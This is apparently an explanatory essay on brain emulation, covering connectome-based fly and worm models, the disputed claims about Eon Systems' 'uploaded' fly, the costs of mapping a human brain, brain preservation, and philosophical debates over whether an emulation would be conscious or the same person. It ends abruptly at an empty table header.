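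Even a perfect wiring map would predict the worm's signals poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of which the worm has more than 300. Some act within seconds and others over hours, so two worms with identical wiring could respond differently to the same touch.

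### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has done better. In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map, with about 127,000 neurons, into a working model. They used one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire":

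T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts and g is its input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron that connects to it through n synapses fires, g rises by 0.275n millivolts if the connection is excitatory and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The input then fades and the voltage returns to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires and resets.

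Because g fades while the voltage is still climbing, the voltage rises by only about a sixth as much as g jumped. Roughly 160 excitatory synapses must therefore act on a resting neuron at once to make it fire.

Every neuron in the model follows the same equations with the same constants. The synapse counts come from the map, and software predicts from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275.

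When researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) fired every time. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the motor neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100. The wiring therefore contains a lot of information about what the brain does, at least for feeding.

The model wrongly predicted that a type of inhibitory neuron called Phantom has no effect on feeding. This may be because all the model's neurons are silent until something activates them. Inhibiting a neuron that has no other input therefore does nothing in the model, whereas in a living brain it might quieten an active cell. The model also missed the role of a neuron type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides.

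### What Eon's fly did

In March 2026, Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had connected this brain model to a simulated body. A video showed the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy".

*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointing out that Eon's later technical post didn't explain the 91 per cent figure. It almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' paper, whose first author now works at Eon. They tested 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were right. The model had no body then, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

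Many of the 164 predictions were also easy to get right. The researchers activated each of 106 types of neuron with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. Only 14 types had this effect. The model identified 10 of them, missed 4 and wrongly included one other type, so it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. The model's score on this test may be the source of the "95% accuracy" that Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* attributes to it.

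The model still did much better than chance, since a random pick of 11 types would include, on average, only one or two of the 14. Its predictions outside this experiment were right 84 per cent of the time. That is a good result for such a simple model, but the predictions were about which neurons affect feeding and grooming, not whether a simulated animal behaves like a fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious than the announcement. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

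1. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand.
4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to send commands to go forward or turn. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) coordinate the leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The model's visual neurons light up in the video but hardly influence what the simulated fly does. None of the connections can change, so the simulated fly can't form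 long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledges.

*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole connectome: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Philip Shiu himself told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

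### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a simulated animal's convincing walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They linked signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though a worm's nervous system has no legs to control.

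The experiment shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful brain model when another part of the system has learned to produce the movement. It doesn't directly refute Eon, which used a different setup and mostly hand-chosen connections between brain and body. Brunton and colleagues also didn't test whether a random network would have done as well as the worm's, which a reviewer criticised in the comments published with *The digital sphinx*. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

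Shuffling the connections is a much better test, and the feeding response in Shiu and colleagues' model passed it. Eon hasn't published a similar test of its embodied fly simulation.

A newer map should help with the missing nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still joined at the neck. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. In one, the fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber on a single track and made little use of visual input.

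Models that include a body can still lead to discoveries. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes one that was used to identify ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. Researchers then tested one of these types in living flies and found that it helps coordinate grooming by suppressing competing movements.

### From a fly to a person

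The human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All, first in 1986 |
| Fly, female | 139,255 in the brain | Whole brain, 2024 |
| Fly, male | 166,700 in the brain and nerve cord | Both, 2026 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, 2024 |

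The mouse sample is a cube cut from the part of the cortex that handles vision. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, so it has fewer neurons than a fly's brain but ten times as many synapses. The Allen Institute, which helped lead the seven-year project, says the team also recorded the neurons' activity. That makes the sample especially useful for learning how structure relates to function. But it can't be treated as a small brain, because many of its connections lead to neurons outside it. People have also checked only a small fraction of its neurons.

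People have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The images of the sample take up about 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain, at roughly 1.3 million cubic millimetres, would need about 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 million petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at a slightly different resolution. Compression might reduce that as much as 128-fold, to around 20,000 petabytes.

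Producing the images would be slow as well. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse brain would keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years. A human brain has about 2,600 times the volume, so the same equipment would take 13,000 years, and finishing in ten years would take 26,000 microscopes. (Eon says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.)

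Correcting the software's mistakes has been the biggest expense. Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and checking the images 7 to 21 billion. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the first worm, the male fly's connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

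That rate won't last. Better software has already reduced some kinds of error at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that checking a cubic millimetre of mammal brain now costs about as much as imaging it. The cost per neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from about 16,500 dollars for the worm to about 100 for recent zebrafish projects. At 100 dollars per neuron, a human connectome would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and at one dollar it would cost 86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows a trend line heading towards one dollar by around 2030, but nobody has achieved that price yet.

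Running a human-sized model looks easier than building one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips available in 2025. Human neurons may well need more, and moving signals between the chips would be difficult, but several companies already own far more chips than that. Researchers have already run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no map of a real person's connections.

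Data about living brains is scarce. Researchers have recorded at most about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1 per cent of its brain, and physical limits may prevent recordings from ever covering a whole mammal brain. Models that researchers call "digital twins" of human brains, unlike the chatbots of the same name, usually rely on MRI scans. In cortex as dense as the human sample, a scan with a resolution of one millimetre would average the activity of about 16,000 neurons into a single number. This could be good enough to plan an operation for epilepsy, but it can't show what any one neuron or synapse does, and simulating more neurons doesn't supply that missing information.

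Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which biological details matter, while engineers make mapping cheaper for mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), an online overview of their findings, describes faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons as plausible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. It gives no such date for humans.

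### Preserving a brain until someone can read it

People who die before emulation is possible could benefit from it only if their brains were preserved for scanning. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists freezing brains in liquid nitrogen among the methods some technologists are pursuing. Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that tear cells apart. Cryonics companies reduce this damage with a kind of antifreeze, but the antifreeze shrinks the brain by drawing water out of it, which makes the connections harder to trace.

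Another method preserves the brain's structure without trying to make the tissue revivable. Technicians pump a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, which locks proteins in place within minutes, and then add antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. In 2018 this method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain so well that synapses were visible throughout the samples that judges examined. The fixative has to reach the brain very soon after the heart stops, before the cells begin to break down, and most people don't die when and where the right equipment is available.

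A well-preserved brain could be stored for centuries until better microscopes exist, but its past activity could not be recorded. If Ann's brain went into storage today, future engineers would have to work out the behaviour of every cell and synapse from what the fixative had preserved. They could roughly estimate the strength of each synapse from its size. They could also use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail, and can label particular molecules that electron microscopes miss.

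Neuroscientists disagree about whether that would be enough. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them in a study published in 2025, and the median estimate was about a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation. Preservation may therefore not work, but it gives anybody who wants to be emulated a much better chance than burial does.

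### How much detail is enough?

Andregg thinks the fly shows how much of the brain's information lies in its wiring. Shiu and colleagues' results support a version of this, because a model in which every neuron is identical shouldn't predict anything if the differences between neurons were all-important. Brains also keep working through fevers, caffeine and the constant replacement of their molecules, so a person can't depend on every molecule being exactly where it is.

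In the worm experiments, by contrast, the wiring failed to predict many of the signals. Feeding and grooming may also be unusually easy to predict from wiring, because they are largely inborn. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very alike and that their wiring drives most of what they do, whereas learning shapes a mammal's cortex much more.

Nearly all flies share the same types of neuron, so researchers can measure a type in one fly and use the result in a model of another. They could do the same for Ann's types of neuron, but not for her memories, which exist in nobody else's brain. To reproduce Ann and not just a human, they would have to read the details specific to her from her own tissue.

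*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* compares emulation to running an old Nintendo game on a laptop. If the program faithfully copies the logic of the console's hardware, every game will work, even untested ones. But engineers designed the console, so they know that its logic matters and the colour of its circuit board doesn't. Nobody has a design specification for the brain, so the comparison shows what successful emulation would look like, but not which details a model can leave out.

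An experiment on a small animal could show how much biological detail an emulation needs. Researchers would record nearly every neuron in a zebrafish larva while it behaved, stimulate neurons one by one to see what each affects, and then preserve the same fish and map its wiring and chemistry. From the map they would build a series of models, adding more detail each time, such as wiring alone, then different types of cell, then neuropeptides. They would test each model on how well it predicted the neurons' responses to stimulation that its builders hadn't seen. Models with shuffled wiring, or with the wiring of a different fish, would serve as controls. If adding more detail stopped improving the predictions, the remaining details probably wouldn't matter for that fish.

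In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes brain emulation, supports judging models by whether their neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, not just by whether the simulated fly reaches its food. Data for such tests are starting to appear. Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines brain-wide activity and wiring from a single larval zebrafish.

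The foundation also asks whether an upload carries a particular individual's memories, which would need a different test. Researchers could train half of a group of worms to avoid a smell, preserve all of them, and give the brains to a team that didn't know which worms had been trained. If the emulations of the trained worms avoided the smell and the others didn't, the team would have recovered a memory from dead tissue. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might survive in a molecule the team hadn't labeled.

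## Whether an artificial copy would be conscious

An emulation could reproduce all of Ann's memories and still have no experiences. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. If the emulation described the taste of coffee exactly as Ann would but experienced nothing, uploading would not give anyone a longer life to enjoy.

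The best-known argument that it would taste the coffee comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

### The argument from gradual replacement

Imagine a gradual upload in which surgeons swap Ann's neurons for silicon chips, each of which responds to every incoming signal exactly as its neuron did. Tiny converters translate between the chips' digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals of the remaining cells, until no neurons are left. The argument has five premises:

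1. A chip can be a functional duplicate of a neuron.
2. If such chips replace Ann's neurons one by one, her brain's functional organisation stays the same, and so does her behaviour.
3. Ann is conscious at the start, so if she isn't conscious at the end, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
4. It wouldn't vanish suddenly.
5. It wouldn't fade.

It follows that the all-silicon brain is conscious.

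Chalmers defends the fourth premise by pointing out that a sudden loss would make all of Ann's experience depend on a single neuron. Surgeons could switch her consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. If they replaced the neuron in smaller pieces, a few molecules would determine whether she was conscious, and no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.

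For the fifth premise, suppose Ann is watching a basketball game with half her neurons replaced. If her consciousness is fading, she might see dull pink where she used to see bright red, and hear the shouting crowd as a distant rumble. But she would still say the shirts were bright red and complain about the noise. She would be rational, conscious and wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers grants that such a case is logically possible but thinks it very unlikely.

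This argument leaves open whether the silicon brain would have the *same* experiences. Suppose it saw blue where Ann sees red. If the surgeons replaced a tenth of her brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to change the colour she saw by enough that a person would normally notice. They could install the chips for that step as a backup circuit with a switch. Each time they flipped the switch, the apple in front of Ann would change colour in her experience, but she wouldn't notice, because her brain's organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers thought in 1995 that this "dancing" was even harder to believe than fading. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

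Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences. Being a computer is an organisational invariant, so a simulated computer is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet because wetness depends on more than organisation. If consciousness is also an organisational invariant, a good enough simulation of Ann's brain would be conscious.

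The rainstorm comparison doesn't show which group consciousness belongs to. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, uses the same example for the opposite conclusion in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, and a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds. Both examples are correct, so the conclusion has to rest on the replacement argument.

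### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

The first premise is a claim about biology, and several critics think it is false. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* collects some of their evidence. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals from their own metabolism. Seth concludes that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is.

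Jaeger argues in *The Cyborg Myth* that no finite list could cover everything a neuron does, because cells grow, repair themselves and change their behaviour according to their history and surroundings. Engineers could therefore never be sure that a chip matched the neuron it replaced. Ann's brain would also have to keep running during every swap, unlike a ship that can be put in dry dock while its planks are replaced.

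The metabolism example is weaker than Seth suggests. He says a perfect replacement would need a silicon-based metabolism, but the chip only has to fire whenever the neuron would have fired. It could do that by keeping a running estimate of the waste the neuron would have produced. Nitric oxide is a more serious problem in a partly replaced brain, because the chips would have to exchange real gas with living cells. A complete emulation would represent the gas as numbers, though perhaps unmanageably many.

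Seth also points out that digital computers can only approximate processes that are continuous or random. An approximation might be good enough for most purposes, since Ann's own brain never does exactly the same thing twice. But the replacement argument depends on her behaviour staying the same. If the chips gradually made her vague and confused, the fading of her consciousness would show in her behaviour and be easier to believe.

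Chalmers can reply that his principle is only that a system is conscious if it is a functional duplicate of a conscious brain. If silicon can't duplicate a neuron, the principle is still true, but we can't use it to determine whether a silicon emulation of Ann would be conscious.

### Would a fading mind notice?

John Searle imagined what it might be like to undergo the replacement. Doctors hold up a red object, and you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see something red. Chalmers replies that nothing in your brain would correspond to the new, panicked thought "I'm going blind", because the remaining neurons would be doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and the chips would be doing what the neurons they replaced would have done. This is a good reply unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain works.

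If Ann couldn't notice the fading, she would have to be badly mistaken about her own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome make this kind of mistake when they insist they can see, although they are blind. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Ann's is working perfectly. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objects that this begs the question. Ann's reasoning counts as unimpaired only if we judge it by function alone, and a process that systematically gets her experiences wrong could well count as impaired.

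Schwitzgebel (2010) makes a similar objection to the switch in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. By design, the rest of the brain receives the same signals whether the neurons or the chips are running, so it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience.

Mogensen's own reply starts from a bronze statue of Aristotle whose metal is replaced with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, then halfway through Ann's replacement there may be no fact about whether she still has her original vivid experience, but she never has a duller one. So she is never definitely conscious and wrong about what she is experiencing.

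This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also has an odd consequence if the surgeons start with all the neurons that handle vision. If Ann then went blind but kept hearing, her failure to notice the blindness would be just the kind of mistake Mogensen wants to avoid. He therefore has to say that her experience exists only as a whole, so whether she could still hear the crowd would depend partly on what her *visual* system was made of.

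He has a second reply for people who think that vague terms have exact but unknowable boundaries. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Ann's experience might likewise stay vivid while the brain activity carrying it degraded, and then disappear suddenly, which would be no stranger than the disappearance of the sentence.

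Chalmers calls his argument a plausibility argument, not a proof, which seems right. It should carry some weight with people who haven't made up their minds. But those who think the all-silicon Ann would have no experiences already accept that a system can describe the taste of coffee in detail without tasting anything, so they have less reason to be shocked if a half-silicon Ann is wrong about the colour of a shirt.

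### From chips to a program

The replacement argument ends with billions of chips wired together like neurons, whereas the usual plan for emulation ends with a program on an ordinary computer. The two systems are physically quite different. The computer stores the state of each neuron as numbers in memory, and its processors fetch the numbers, update them and write them back.

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each state depends on the earlier states of the parts and on outside inputs. A physical system has that organisation if its parts cause one another to change in the same pattern. To extend his thought experiment from chips to a program, he imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people gradually take on more jobs, keeping written records, until one person does all the work by updating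 marks on paper. Chalmers thinks the whole system would still be conscious, though the person updating the marks wouldn't share its experiences.

Many people will feel that the argument has gone wrong. Searle thought it obvious that a system of water pipes wouldn't be conscious, however well organised, and Block said much the same about a system made up of the population of China. Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons seems just as unlikely to produce consciousness, but it does. This makes the intuition about pipes unreliable but doesn't show that it's false.

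A more precise objection is that one neuron in a brain directly affects the next, while the marks in the paper version do nothing to one another unless somebody reads them and follows the rules. Chalmers treats that person as a "causal facilitator", so that one mark still causes another to change. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whose work Seth discusses, worries that if we are too generous about what counts as a part, a bucket of water could briefly have the organisation of a brain. Shiller argues that parts must play their roles through their own causal powers, and that current neural networks fail this test.

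Brains and programs also differ in timing. A program carries out the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps, but a brain must stay active to survive. Chalmers's definition specifies the order of states but not their speed, so it seems to imply that an emulation of Ann would still taste her coffee even if one sip took a century to compute.

A person could accept the whole argument about chips and still reject its extension to programs.

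### Hardware, life and bodies

*Integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, rejects that extension. It measures a physical system's integration, which is how much its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. According to the theory, more integrated systems are more conscious. The theory applies the measure to the hardware, because a program isn't a physical thing with causes and effects of its own. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analyzed a very simple computer simulating a small network. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to the theory they did not have the same experiences, because the computer's circuits lacked the network's causal structure.

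On this theory, an emulation of Ann on an ordinary computer would have practically no consciousness, whatever it said. Chips physically connected like her neurons might be as conscious as she is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, could be more conscious than a human brain by the theory's measure. Tononi accepted this strange consequence, but others may reasonably take it as evidence against the theory.

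According to Searle's *biological naturalism*, brain processes cause consciousness much as a stomach causes digestion, and a program can't replace them because it only manipulates symbols. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle said a computer running the same program wouldn't either. Defenders of machine consciousness reply that the man is only one part of the system. Searle allowed that an artificial machine could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he couldn't say which powers those are.

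Seth proposes more specifically that consciousness is connected with life. He thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The most basic guesses concern the state of the body, because the brain's main function is to regulate the body and keep it alive. In his view, moods and emotions are how this regulation feels. It extends to individual cells, which constantly rebuild themselves and would die if they stopped. A computer, by contrast, doesn't have to do anything to continue existing. Seth doesn't claim that all living things are conscious, or that life has to be based on carbon. He admits that he has no decisive argument and that his position is a minority view.

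Seth also points out that everything that most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, since until the twentieth century everything that could play a good game of chess was alive too. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build machines that have them.

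A dilemma in Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* applies to both Searle and Seth. If biology gives animals some ability that computers can't match, someone has to say what that ability is, and computers may soon be able to do most of what a frog does. If computers can match every ability and still not be conscious, then consciousness makes no difference to what a mind can do, which is hard to believe of something that seems so important. Schwitzgebel adds that intelligent aliens probably have very different chemistry from ours, and it would be odd if only creatures like us were conscious. This point counts less against Seth, who can accept conscious aliens as long as they are alive.

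Seth also sees a contradiction in people's hopes of uploading themselves. If uploading requires an extremely detailed brain model, he says, that suggests something besides computation matters. But the detail might be needed just to get the computation right. An engineer copying an unfamiliar machine may have to measure every part because she doesn't know which ones matter.

*Embodied* views hold that a mind depends on continuous interaction between a brain, a body and an environment. Their supporters often compare the mind to a steam engine's governor, which controls the engine's speed without calculating anything. Its two weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and this closes a valve. Supporters of emulation can answer that people have vivid experiences in dreams, when they barely interact with the world. But a dreamer's brain is still regulating a body, including its heartbeat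 and hormones. An emulation might therefore need at least a simulated body, and the stricter versions of the view would require a real one.

The views have different implications for three kinds of copy:

| View | Program on an ordinary computer | Brain-like hardware | Partly replaced brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if detailed enough | Conscious | Fully conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Practically not conscious | Conscious, if the physical causes and effects match | Depends on how the new parts are built and connected |
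| Searle | Not conscious | Only if it has the brain's causal powers | Consciousness could shrink while behaviour stays the same |
| Seth | Very unlikely to be conscious | More plausible, especially if it is lifelike | Consciousness could change without the person noticing |
| Embodied views | Doubtful, especially without a body | More plausible with a body to control | Probably conscious while the living body still plays its part |

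Brain-like hardware varies in how much it depends on its physical material. Some chips communicate in spikes, as neurons do, but are otherwise ordinary digital devices. Other devices depend on their material much more. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process resembling evolution to configure electronic chips, and some of the results worked only at particular room temperatures. The more a device depends on its material, the harder it is to copy onto other hardware, so an Ann who needed such a device couldn't easily be backed up.

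### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports the most relevant survey, conducted in February and March 2025 with 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as "any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience", which includes brain simulations as well as AI systems. Caviola and Saad told participants to count only digital minds with at least a roughly human capacity for welfare.

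The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median estimates of the chance that this will happen were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants thought that brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital mind would probably be an AI system trained by machine learning.

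Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. For comparison, the 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers which groups have some conscious members, with "future AI systems" as one option. About 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards including them, 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it, and most of the rest were neutral. The question didn't mention emulations, so the results don't show how many philosophers would consider a copy of a human brain conscious.

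The two surveys also asked for different kinds of answer. Two philosophers who put the probability of machine consciousness at 60 and 40 per cent might lean in opposite directions, though they hardly disagree. Neither survey is strong evidence of who is right, because nobody has yet confirmed a case of machine consciousness from which the experts could have learned.

### Could any test decide?

Asking the emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. If it is a functional duplicate of Ann, it will say yes, because she would. Chalmers, Searle and Seth can all predict this answer, so it gives no reason to prefer one of their views over another.

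Some proposed tests try to get around the problem. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested replacing part of a person's brain with a chip and asking the person whether any experience is missing. If the chip is a perfect functional duplicate, the person will say nothing has changed. If the person reports a loss, the chip wasn't a perfect duplicate, and a better one might have worked. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner also proposed testing whether an AI that has never encountered human talk about consciousness comes up with the idea by itself. This second test can't work for an emulation of Ann, because her memories are full of such talk.

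Comparing the brains of people who are awake with those of people under anaesthetic wouldn't show whether an emulation would be conscious. When people lose consciousness, both the activity of their neurons and the underlying biology change. An emulation would reproduce the pattern of activity without the biology, and researchers couldn't tell from the comparison which of the two matters. A researcher who chose one would already be relying on a theory of consciousness.

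The same difficulty arises when researchers try to change the biology while keeping the functional organisation fixed. Suppose a drug altered the electrical fields inside a volunteer's cells without affecting anything the neurons did. The volunteer would report no change, because the report could differ only if the neurons did something different. Reports therefore can never reveal a difference in experience between two systems that work in exactly the same way.

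Experiments can still settle part of the disagreement. Seth's and Jaeger's doubts about functional duplicates would look weaker if engineers replaced a small piece of an animal's brain and the animal behaved normally for years, and stronger if every replacement failed in ways that better engineering couldn't fix. A theory that correctly predicted many details of human experience would also deserve more trust when applied to machines. This evidence would be indirect, but scientists often rely on indirect evidence for things they can't observe.

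Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He compares the doubt to the idea that people of another ethnicity are zombies. He may well be right about what people will believe, but the comparison is unfair to the doubters. People of every ethnicity have the same kind of brain, so we can conclude that they are all conscious without knowing whether consciousness depends on function or biology. We would need to know that before drawing the same conclusion about an emulation.

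## Whether the copy would be the same person

Even if Ann's emulation is conscious and remembers her childhood, Ann might be dead, and the emulation might be somebody else who is exactly like her. Philosophers call being one and the same thing *numerical identity*, and exact likeness doesn't guarantee it. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson gives the example of a replica of the Rosetta Stone that matches the original down to its finest atomic structure. The replica would still be a different stone, because it wasn't carved in the second century BC.

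Chalmers makes the same point about people. He imagines a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. He thinks the twin would have the same experiences as he does. But if someone killed Chalmers, he would still be dead, and the twin's survival would be at most a consolation. So an argument that uploading preserves Ann's consciousness doesn't show that Ann herself survives.

In teletransportation, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Optimists think the traveller arrives, while pessimists think the traveller dies and a replica arrives. People disagree about uploading in the same way, and Chalmers gives a strong argument for each side.

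### Two Daves

Suppose a clinic uploads Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and Dave's friends, and it seems natural to say that they are his because he is Dave. The pessimist's argument has two premises:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave in nondestructive uploading, he isn't Dave in destructive uploading either.

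It follows that Dave doesn't survive destructive uploading. The first premise is hard to deny because BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as the upload does. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, yet one can be asleep while the other plays chess. The second premise is plausible because the clinic makes the same scan and runs the same program in both cases, and it's hard to see how destroying a brain could change who the program is.

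In a book excerpt published in Nautilus, Susan Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him to an android body. After the scan, he realises that he is still the man with the tumour. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern isn't enough to be Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the android doesn't. This condition would rule out any survival by scanning.

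### One per cent a month

The optimist argues from gradual replacement, at a rate of 1 per cent of Dave's brain a month for 100 months:

1. The person after each month's operation is the person who was there before it.
2. If that is true of every operation, the person after 100 months is Dave.

The second premise is just repeated use of the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that one of the operations ended Dave's life. If the surgeons worked in small enough steps, a single neuron would then make the difference between life and death. People lose neurons all the time, and some of those losses might also be fatal without anybody noticing. A pessimist could say instead that Dave disappears gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too.

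Chalmers strengthens the argument by supposing that Dave stays awake during the replacements. If none of them interrupts his consciousness, a single stream runs from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think that Dave is there throughout.

The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is very close to destructive uploading. If Dave survives the slow version and speed makes no difference, he survives the instant version as well. The two arguments therefore reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, and at least one of these claims must be false:

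| Claim | Who can deny it | What the denial costs |
|---|---|---|
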